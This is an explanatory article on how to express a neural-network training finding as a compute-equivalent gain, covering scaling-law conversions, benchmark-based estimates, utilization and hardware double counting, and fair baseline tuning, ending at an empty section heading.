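# How to estimate what a single finding about neural network training is worth in computing power

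## What it means to price a training finding in compute

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers can get a better model by using more computing power for training or by changing the training process. A lot of research on neural networks consists of such changes, for example a new way to update the parameters, a different layer inside the network, or a cleaner set of documents.

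Suppose a team reports that its change lowers a model's prediction error by 3 percent. It is hard to tell from the percentage alone whether that is a lot, so it is more useful to estimate how many times as much computing power the old method would need to reach the same error. This multiplier is called the compute-equivalent gain, and it lets us compare an optimizer, a data filter and a bigger budget for chips on one scale.

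### Compute, loss and the curve that joins them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the rule of thumb that most people use to count them. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs roughly

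$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. For the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.76 × 10²³. An error of that size mostly cancels when the old and new methods use the same architecture. If the finding changes the architecture itself, the error does not cancel and can be as large as a claimed gain of 1.1×.

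Loss is the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues measure the error in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 5 percent, taken as a geometric mean.

Loss falls as compute rises, and over wide ranges it does so regularly enough that a simple formula fits it. This formula is a scaling law:

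$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The scaling exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor cannot be certain which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without such a floor, though they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because different experimental regimes have different slopes.

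Percentage drops in loss understate what a finding is worth in compute because the exponents are small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of very small models and fitted a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093. On that curve, a model trained with 10¹⁷ operations has a loss of about 4.16. Doubling the compute lowers the loss to about 4.02, a drop of 3.4 percent. The imaginary team's 3 percent drop would therefore be worth nearly twice the compute at that scale. With more compute, where the curve is flatter, the same drop in loss would be worth more.

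### From two runs to one multiplier

A training recipe is all the choices that define a training run except its data and compute: the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each stage), the parameters' starting values and so on. The baseline is the older or simpler recipe that researchers measure a finding against.

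If the new recipe reaches a given loss with 1 unit of compute and the baseline needs 2, the compute-equivalent gain is 2×.

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), in which Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C and given the technique, then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that performs as well without it. The gain is C′/C. C′ is hard to determine because usually nobody has trained a model without the technique at exactly that compute, so researchers have to estimate it from a scaling law or from whatever larger models exist.

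Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often estimate only a lower bound on a gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20×, but it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much more.

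They also ask that every model in the comparison be compute-optimal, meaning that its split of compute between parameters and tokens gives the best result. Without this condition, the ratio can be badly inflated. If the baseline model was too large and trained on too little text, part of the gain credited to the new technique comes from fixing that mistake.

Gundlach and colleagues generalize the definition by writing the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single multiplier is the value of this function at one budget. The two definitions state the gain at different budgets. In the example above, Davidson and colleagues would report a gain of 2× at 1 unit, the new method's budget, while Gundlach and colleagues would report 2× at 2 units, the old method's budget. This makes no difference when the gain is the same at every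 scale, but when the gain changes with scale, a multiplier is ambiguous unless its budget is stated.

A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A team that trains with 10²⁴ operations and a recipe twice as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴, so it gets the model that the baseline would have produced with twice the compute. The figure is meaningful only relative to a baseline. Against an even older recipe that needed three times as much compute as the new one, the same run would have an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴.

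The gain also depends on the test. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this extra training gave a gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions and more than 130× on some other language benchmarks. They found no gain on many benchmarks. More training compute tends to improve results across tests, but a technique with a large multiplier on one test may not help on others.

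Many kinds of finding can be valued in compute, including optimizers, learning-rate schedules, and normalization methods, which rescale the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. Data filters, which decide which documents a model trains on, can also be valued this way. So can allocation rules, which set how to divide a compute budget between model size and data and add no component to the network. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher because of such a rule. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired the published recipes of successive years with the public text collections of the same years and derived multipliers for both the recipes and the text collections.

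Researchers often use an ablation to estimate how much compute a single component saves. They take a finished training recipe, remove or revert one component, and measure how much more compute the recipe then needs to match the original's performance. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several standard parts of a small Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Normalization and the choice of optimizer gave the larger gains, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed from one another.

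### Who uses these numbers

Forecasters use compute multipliers to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability. If better methods keep reducing the compute that a capability requires, developers will reach it sooner than the growth of their budgets alone would suggest, and smaller organisations will be able to afford it soon after. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many forecasts assume training efficiency improves smoothly and exponentially, whatever the scale of compute. That assumption can be no more reliable than the multipliers it is based on.

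Findings that save compute can weaken government rules that apply only to models above a certain training compute. If a rule starts at 10²⁵ operations, a finding worth 2× lets a developer match a model at that threshold with half the operations, and the rule doesn't cover the new model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses a related gap, in which later techniques make an already trained model more capable, and suggests that regulators could add a safety buffer stated in "equivalent pre-training compute". It also describes such techniques as unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, which seems right for general ability. The InstructGPT figures are a reason for caution about narrow, dangerous abilities, because the size of the buffer would depend heavily on which test the regulator chose.

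Developers use compute multipliers to decide whether a new recipe deserves a large training run, and sometimes to advertise it. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training operations required to reach a specific level of performance. It claims that the new recipe reaches the same capabilities as its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta is reporting on its own product, and the figure combines the effects of changes to architecture, optimization and data curation, so it doesn't show how much compute any one of them saves.

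An AI safety researcher who happens to find a change that speeds up training may want to know how much publishing it would advance capabilities in general. A change worth 5× is more worrying than one worth 1.05×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, also looks at such multipliers for evidence on whether people working on a machine learning problem quickly get close to the best achievable efficiency, or whether orders of magnitude of improvement remain that would take thousands of person-years to find.

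### An insider's account of typical sizes

Most large developers keep their findings to themselves, so outsiders have little direct evidence about how big these gains usually are. One account is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. He writes that every frontier company regularly discovers what he calls compute multipliers. Small ones of about 1.2× are frequent, medium ones of about 2× turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10× come "every once in a while". In his illustration, a 2× multiplier lets a company reach 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He adds that companies still spend as much as before, or more, and use the gain to train a smarter model.

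Amodei is in a position to know, but his essay gives no measurements to support the three sizes. His multiplier is also defined more loosely than the compute-equivalent gain. He counts dollars, while Gundlach and colleagues count operations, and he includes ways of running the same model more efficiently on the hardware. He says that new generations of chips have the same effect. Software that performs the same operations in half the time is a 2× multiplier by his definition, but 1×, or no gain, when counted in FLOP.

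*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how the same improvement can be counted twice. A company uses 60 percent of the theoretical speed of its chips. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back to 60. If someone records that recovery as a 1.5× multiplier and also counts the added chips at their full speed, they double-count the improvement. The example is the essay author's unconfirmed guess about how Amodei reaches his totals, and the author claims no experience of training language models.

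The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues fit the lower part of Amodei's range reasonably well, with most single changes below 1.5× and a few close to 2× or above it. They offer much less evidence for the rare 10×. Only one architecture change in their experiments passes 10× at the larger scales they tested: replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer. If small gains multiplied without overlapping, about thirteen findings of 1.2× would equal one of 10×. In practice they tend to overlap, so it would take more.

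### The order of work

For the team with the 3 percent improvement, an estimate goes through six steps, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Choose the measure. Loss is the natural choice when both methods predict the same text, cut into the same tokens. Patel and Han could not use it to compare text collections, because loss on one collection is not comparable with loss on another, and they turned to a set of benchmark questions.
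2. Run the comparison. The baseline needs as much care as the new method, above all in its hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that someone has to choose before training starts. A neglected baseline makes any finding look good.
3. Test it at several scales. A gain of 2× on a small model may grow, shrink or vanish on a model with a thousand times the compute.
4. Divide the credit. If the team changed the optimizer, the normalization and the data together, the multiplier belongs to the package, and the separate gains will not necessarily multiply to the total.
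5. Check against history. If the literature of a decade is full of 2× findings, models should have become more efficient by something like their product, and records of past models give a rough idea of whether they did.
6. Ask what would have happened without the finding. If another laboratory would have come up with the same optimizer four months later, the first team has given the field the use of a 2× gain for those four months.

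## Turning a difference in performance into a compute multiplier

Suppose a team trains one model with the old recipe and one with the new recipe, and the new model has the lower loss. The team can turn this difference into a compute multiplier in two ways. It can pick a loss that both recipes reach and divide the compute the old recipe needed by the compute the new recipe needed. Or it can compare two runs that used the same compute and use a scaling law to convert the gap in loss into compute.

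Gundlach and colleagues used the ratio at equal loss for their ablations. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the scaling curve, and it sometimes works on other people's published runs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated the gain from the Transformer using the translation results in the paper that introduced it. A base Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations did at least as well as an earlier model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, which puts the gain above 20×. A larger Transformer performed about as well as an ensemble trained with roughly 50 times the compute, so they give a range of 20× to 50×. The upper end looks too high, because part of the 50× comes from training several models for the ensemble instead of one.

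Published runs rarely allow such a direct comparison. A team testing its own idea often has one run of each recipe at the same compute budget, and then it has to convert the difference in performance into a compute multiplier.

### From a gap in loss to a multiplier

Assume that the old recipe follows the scaling law from the previous section, with the irreducible loss now written as E:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

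With compute C, the old recipe ends at a loss L_old, so L_old − E = A·C^(−α). The new recipe uses the same compute and ends at a lower loss, L_new. To match it, the old recipe needs a larger budget C′, for which L_new − E = A·C′^(−α). Dividing one equation by the other removes A:

$$\frac{L_{\text{old}}-E}{L_{\text{new}}-E} = \left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives the gain:

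$$\text{gain} = \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}-E}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose a finding lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.98. For small Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a floor of E = 1.9 and an exponent of α = 0.093. The losses above the floor are then 1.10 and 1.08, and their ratio is 1.0185. Raising that ratio to the power 1/α, which is 10.75, gives 1.22. So lowering the loss by less than 1 percent is worth 22 percent more compute.

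A power that large magnifies errors too. The table shows how the answer moves when one input changes.

| Old loss → new loss | E | α | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00 → 2.98 | 1.9 | 0.093 | 1.22× |
| 3.00 → 2.98 | 1.9 | 0.154 | 1.13× |
| 3.00 → 2.98 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 1.44× |
| 3.00 → 2.98 | 1.68 | 0.093 | 1.18× |
| 3.00 → 2.98 | 2.01 | 0.093 | 1.25× |
| 3.00 → 2.995 | 1.9 | 0.093 | 1.05× |
| 2.30 → 2.28 | 1.9 | 0.093 | 1.74× |

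The multiplier depends most on the exponent. With α = 0.05, the same gap is worth 1.44×, twice the extra compute. Using an exponent from another paper is therefore risky. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and different text. With that exponent, the gap would be worth only 1.13×.

The values 1.68 and 2.01 for E are the ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues list from other studies. A team can't really change E and leave α alone, even though E looks less important, because both come from fitting the same curve. A higher E goes with a larger α, and the two changes partly cancel within the range of the data. For a small gap, only the slope of the old recipe's curve at that point matters. On the curve above, doubling the compute at a loss of 3.00 lowers the loss by 0.069. A gap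 of 0.02 is 0.29 of that, so the multiplier is 2 to the power 0.29, which is again 1.22. A team that has trained the old recipe at two or three nearby budgets can measure this slope directly, which is safer than relying on a published fit.

Chance also adds error, because two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses if they start from different random parameter values or see the text in a different order. If chance alone produces a difference of 0.005, the formula turns it into a gain of 1.05×, so a claimed gain of 1.05× from one pair of runs could be due entirely to chance. In the main example, an error of 0.005 in either direction would put the gain anywhere from 1.16× to 1.28×.

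### When the two recipes have different exponents

The formula uses the old recipe's curve. The new recipe's curve gives the same answer if both recipes share the same E and α, but not if the exponents differ.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, the older type of network, and A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the Transformer, with a floor of E = 1.9 for both. At 10¹⁷ operations, the LSTM's loss is 2.88 above the floor and the Transformer's is 2.26, a ratio of about 1.27. That ratio corresponds to a compute multiplier of 37× along the LSTM's curve and 14× along the Transformer's.

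Both numbers are correct, but they use different definitions from the previous section. An LSTM would need 37 times as much compute, about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁷. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations using a fourteenth of the compute, about 7 × 10¹⁵. The choice of definition changes the result here by a factor of almost three.

I would trust the 14× figure more than the 37×. The largest LSTM in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 37× relies on extending the LSTM's curve well past the data. The 14× only requires extending the Transformer's curve slightly below 10¹⁶ operations, where the fit begins.

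### What loss can and cannot compare

Loss is an average over so many predictions that it can reveal small differences a test of a few hundred questions would miss. But it has two weaknesses that matter here.

Loss per token can't be compared directly between models that use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats per token on the 250 tokens has a total loss of 750 nats. A model with a loss of 3.6 on the 200 tokens has a total of 720, so it predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token. Converting each total to bits and dividing by the passage's length in bytes gives bits per byte, a common unit for such comparisons. The two models score 1.08 and 1.04.

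No such conversion exists for different text, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore scored their text collections on benchmark questions.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in everything people want from a model. Josephson (2025) lists this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* as a limitation of his experiments with Sanderson and colleagues, which measured gains by loss on web text rather than by what the models could do. I think loss is still the better measure for an optimizer or a normalization method, but it wouldn't capture the main benefit of a method that teaches a model to follow instructions or use a calculator.

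### Gains from benchmark scores

Davidson and colleagues had to use benchmarks because most of the techniques they studied aim at particular tasks. When a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it, as Toolformer beat GPT-3, they divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's to get a lower bound on the compute multiplier. If the smaller model fell just short, they used the same ratio as a rough estimate. When they had scores for models of several sizes without the technique, they could also fit a curve of score against compute, find the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model with the technique, and divide by that model's compute.

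One example is a verifier, a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human judgments of every step in a solution, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Without step-by-step judgments, using a larger model with roughly 200 times the training compute had raised it by 20 points. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

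The same calculation can convert noise in a test score into a compute multiplier. If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question test, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On the same straight line, 3.5 points correspond to a multiplier of 200^(3.5/20), or about 2.5×, which is larger than the multiplier for many real findings.

The method is very unreliable when bigger models hardly improve on the test. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a gain of more than 67×. A straight-line fit gave 1,700×. When Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the fit gave 1,200,000×. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the corresponding figures were 5× and 6×. Davidson and colleagues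 call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is the wrong shape. They add that a huge gain may only mean that more training compute barely improves scores on that test, which is a more extreme form of the small-exponent problem.

The choice of baseline models can matter just as much. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Using the PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues found gains of about 9× or more on several tasks, but the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which inflated the gain. They repeated the estimate with models from Anthropic whose size and training data were probably better balanced, and seven of eight datasets gave gains between 1.2× and 2×. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompting, so the estimate was meaningless. The newer datasets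 also involved less mathematics, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't isolate the effect of the undertrained baseline.

Finally, developers can train for a benchmark. Epoch AI's newsletter warns that this raises scores more than it improves real use, so estimates based on benchmarks overstate progress. The newsletter's guess is that the effect is modest, because models do generalize to some extent, but it can't be more precise. The InstructGPT figure of more than 3,900× is a clear example of the problem, because OpenAI trained the model to produce answers that people prefer and then measured how often people preferred them.

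### The estimate for reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics tests, and the extra training probably added less than 20 percent to its training compute.

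In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9×. They repeated this with two mathematics tests and several other pairs of models. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

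A model like o1 benefits from both its extra training and the longer time it spends on each question. To separate the two effects, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The training and the thinking contributed about equally, so a gain of 10× would be roughly 3× from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and a multiplier in training compute doesn't include the cost of those tokens, which the developer pays every time someone uses the model.

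The estimate could also be too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so fitting a curve to their scores attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. This makes the curve too steep, and it underestimates the extra compute needed to reach o1's score. Ho and Berg call their figures highly uncertain, and they found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they looked at. I would read the 10× as a sign that reasoning was worth far more than a typical training tweak on tests with checkable answers.

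### Operations, hours or money

So far "compute" has meant arithmetic operations. A developer, however, pays for time on chips, and the same operations can take more or less time. The relation is

operations = number of chips × theoretical speed × time × utilization,

where utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that a run actually achieves.

Some findings, such as FlashAttention, shorten training without reducing the number of operations. Attention, the part of a Transformer that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, produces a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The standard program writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back. On Nvidia's A100, that memory is about ten times slower than the small memory next to the processing units. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the table into blocks that fit in the fast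 memory and keeps running totals, so the program never has to store the whole table. In the backward pass, the program recalculates the blocks because that is quicker than fetching them from main memory.

FlashAttention computes mathematically the same result as standard attention, so the loss doesn't change. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, it cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, while the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. For attention alone, the multiplier is therefore 5.7× measured in time and about 0.9× measured in operations. Under the 6ND rule it is exactly 1×, since the numbers of parameters and tokens don't change. Attention is only part of a training run, and the gain for a whole run depends on the model and the software used for comparison. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large 15 percent faster than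 the record at the time, and GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common implementations.

These measures are easy to mix up. Sanderson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain in operations, but they calculate their 11× for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B from the hours the two models spent on different chips. For sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens, they compare against an older model that had twice the parameters and took 1.33 units of time per step instead of 0.55, and they multiply the two ratios to get 4.8×. But the extra parameters are presumably one reason the older model's steps took longer, so this seems to count its size twice. Time per step alone gives 2.4×. Josephson reports a combined gain of 3.5× from layer normalization, rotary position embeddings (a way to encode word order) and FlashAttention. FlashAttention neither lowers the loss nor saves operations,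 so it can have added to that figure only if "compute" meant time.

A multiplier measured in money also includes changes in the price of chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small training program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests, as a rough guess, 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from software that uses the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. On that split, only the last two would reduce the number of operations needed, by a combined 40×.

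All three measures are valid. Operations suit a regulator whose threshold is in FLOP, hours suit a developer with a fixed number of chips, and money suits a small laboratory that wants to know when it can afford a model. Errors arise when someone combines a multiplier in one measure with a growth rate in another.

### Counting utilization twice

Byrnes suspects this kind of double counting in Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. In his example, a company's utilization fell from 60 to 40 percent and then recovered. Suppose the company also went from 10,000 chips to 20,000. With utilization at 60 percent before and after, it can perform twice as many operations per day. A forecaster who records 2× for the added chips and another 1.5× for the engineering gets 3×, which is too high because the engineering only restored the lost utilization.

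The same thing can happen with new hardware. A company might buy chips that run faster when they store numbers with fewer bits, and its engineers then adapt the training method to keep the model from getting worse. If this cuts the price of training by a factor of 1.3, the engineers may call it an algorithmic gain of 1.3×. An outsider who tracks the theoretical speed of chips per dollar has already counted the same gain as better hardware.

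Byrnes also argues that such gains can't keep compounding, because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent and a number cannot take up less than one bit. He accepts that they can be large for a particular setup, perhaps 20× if the starting code is crude. A reader who commented on the first version of his essay collected utilization figures for well-known training systems:

| System | Year | Chips | Utilization |
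| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and the figures don't rise steadily. Engineers still made progress, since Megatron-LM's 30 percent comes from a single chip, which never has to wait for data from another, whereas Llama 4 had to keep 32,000 chips busy together. But most of their work allowed developers to use more chips, so its value is already included in the growth of training compute.

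The safest approach is to count the operations a run actually performed and to measure the efficiency gain in operations too. Utilization then affects only the compute figure. An estimate that counts chips at their theoretical speed can instead put changes in utilization into the efficiency figure, but it has to include the drop from 60 to 40 percent as well as the recovery.

Anthropic's figure of 52×, from June 2026, is a speed-up of training code, not a compute-equivalent gain. If the faster code performs the same operations, the gain in operations is 1×. With the same operations, on the same chip and at the same numerical precision, a 52× speed-up is possible only if the original code used less than 2 percent of the chip's theoretical speed. A large training run that already reaches 40 percent could gain at most 2.5× in this way.

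## Running a fair comparison between the new method and the old

The conversions above assume that the old recipe did about as well as it could, which is often false. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and many papers on rival optimizers compare against it using the settings OpenAI chose for GPT-3. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, changed only the learning rate in that recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters, and AdamW reached the same loss up to twice as fast. So a team that tunes its own optimizer but leaves AdamW at the GPT-3 settings can report a 2× gain for an optimizer that is no better than AdamW.

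### Setting up the two arms

Both methods should train on the same text, split into the same tokens, and their recipes should differ in only one component. How the text is shuffled can also affect the result. Sophia is an optimizer with a claimed 2× gain over AdamW, and its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, the developers' program didn't fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW's best learning rate is much lower on such text than on shuffled text. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, Sophia gave no significant gain for models under 0.5 billion parameters.

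The team has to tune each arm's hyperparameters separately, even if the arms differ in only one component. For example, Wen and colleagues found that the best strength of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, is about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer. If both arms share one value, at least one of them runs below its best. Tuning should start with the learning rate, which needed retuning across scales for all ten optimizers that the study checked for this.

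A learning-rate search tries values spaced by a constant factor. For their scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues used eight values, each about 1.8 times the previous one, and trained each model on only 5 percent of its compute-optimal number of tokens. They then fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and chose the rate at its lowest point. If the best value tried is at the edge of the range, the range has to be extended. Short trial runs save compute, but the best settings can change in longer runs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) tuned their optimizers on 2.1 billion tokens and had to retune them for runs of 16.8 billion, where a commonly used setting of AdamW was worse than an alternative.

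The team then repeats the comparison with several random seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate the starting parameters and the order of the text. Using the same seed for both methods in each pair of runs helps, because the two runs then share some of the same random variation. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, with five seeds for each of four small models.

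Suppose five pairs of runs put the new recipe ahead by 0.018, 0.022, 0.020, 0.024 and 0.016 nats. The mean is 0.020, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.024. At a loss of 3.00 on the small-Transformer curve, this gain is worth 1.22× in compute, as in the previous section, with an interval from 1.17× to 1.27×. The interval covers only chance differences between runs, not an error in the exponent or a better learning rate that nobody tried.

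Tuning can also turn luck into an apparent gain. Suppose two recipes are equally good, every setting works equally well, and the final loss varies by about 0.005 from run to run by chance. If a team tries 20 settings for its own recipe and 3 for the baseline, and keeps the best of each, its own recipe will come out ahead by about 0.005 on average. On the same curve, that is an apparent gain of 1.05×. Akhtar and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the settings with one seed, then retraining with those settings on five other seeds.

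### Choosing where to compare

The team can report a ratio at equal loss only if every arm reaches that loss. It should also compare finished runs, because the optimizer that is ahead halfway through may end up behind. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while this happens.

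They therefore trained AdamW to completion on several amounts of data and fitted a curve for each model size N:

$$\hat L_N(D) = a_N D^{-b_N} + c_N,$$

where D is the number of tokens. If another optimizer reaches a loss L with D_new tokens, they solve the equation for the number of tokens D_AdamW at which AdamW would reach L. The gain is D_AdamW/D_new. Since the model size is the same in both arms, the 6ND rule makes this a ratio of operations as well.

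The result depends on how much data the model gets. Hoffmann and colleagues put the compute-optimal amount at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers often call 1× Chinchilla. Wen and colleagues trained some models at 8× Chinchilla or more. With that much data, each further token helps a small model very little, so AdamW needs a larger multiple of its tokens to close the same gap in loss. This may partly explain why the best optimizers in their tests show larger gains with more data.

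### Component by component

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. They trained each variant at the default learning rate of about 0.0056 and at 0.0032 and 0.01, and searched further if the default was not the best. They then measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached. At that loss, a model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5 percent.

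| Change | What the component does | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies the nonlinear step inside each layer; SwiGLU adds a gate that scales the signal | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens; the rotary kind rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position | 1.44× |
| Normalization before instead of after each block | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
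| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Does the same job without subtracting the mean | 1.09× |
| One common learning-rate schedule instead of another | Sets how the size of the updates changes during training | under 1.05× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Turns gradients into parameter updates | 1.67× |

The larger gains are probably real for a model of this size, but the small ones are less certain. If we extend the fitted curve slightly below its range, a 5 percent gain at a loss of 5.3 corresponds to a difference of about 0.015 nats, while the 1.87× gain from normalization corresponds to about 0.2. Gundlach and colleagues describe no repeated runs with other seeds, and a chance difference of 0.01 nats would account for most of a 5 percent gap between schedules but would hardly affect the normalization figure.

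Some of these gains also depend on the test conditions. The ablation models process only 128 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the value of rotary encoding to change with passage length. They compare their 44 percent estimate with 70 percent from Sanderson and colleagues and 10 to 30 percent from EleutherAI, a group that develops open models.

AdamW's gain over SGD (stochastic gradient descent) depends on the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. AdamW also divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move. Gundlach and colleagues report that *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković et al., 2025) found that the gap becomes very small with the right batch size and other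 settings, though researchers had long thought SGD was inherently worse for Transformers. They followed that paper's recommendations, using batches of 64 sequences, high momentum (which carries much of the previous update into the next one) and no weight decay. With these settings, AdamW's remaining gain was 1.67×.

The researchers found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences. Large developers use far bigger batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so AdamW is worth more than 1.67× to them.

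Sanderson and colleagues ran a similar test with nanoGPT, a compact program for training models in the style of GPT-2. They trained models of two sizes, and the changes they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Because those changes include FlashAttention, the figure is hard to compare with the ablation results. They also define compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps, which works only if both arms of the comparison process the same number of tokens per step. A recipe with batches twice as large might need fewer steps without needing fewer operations.

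### Earlier cases of neglected baselines

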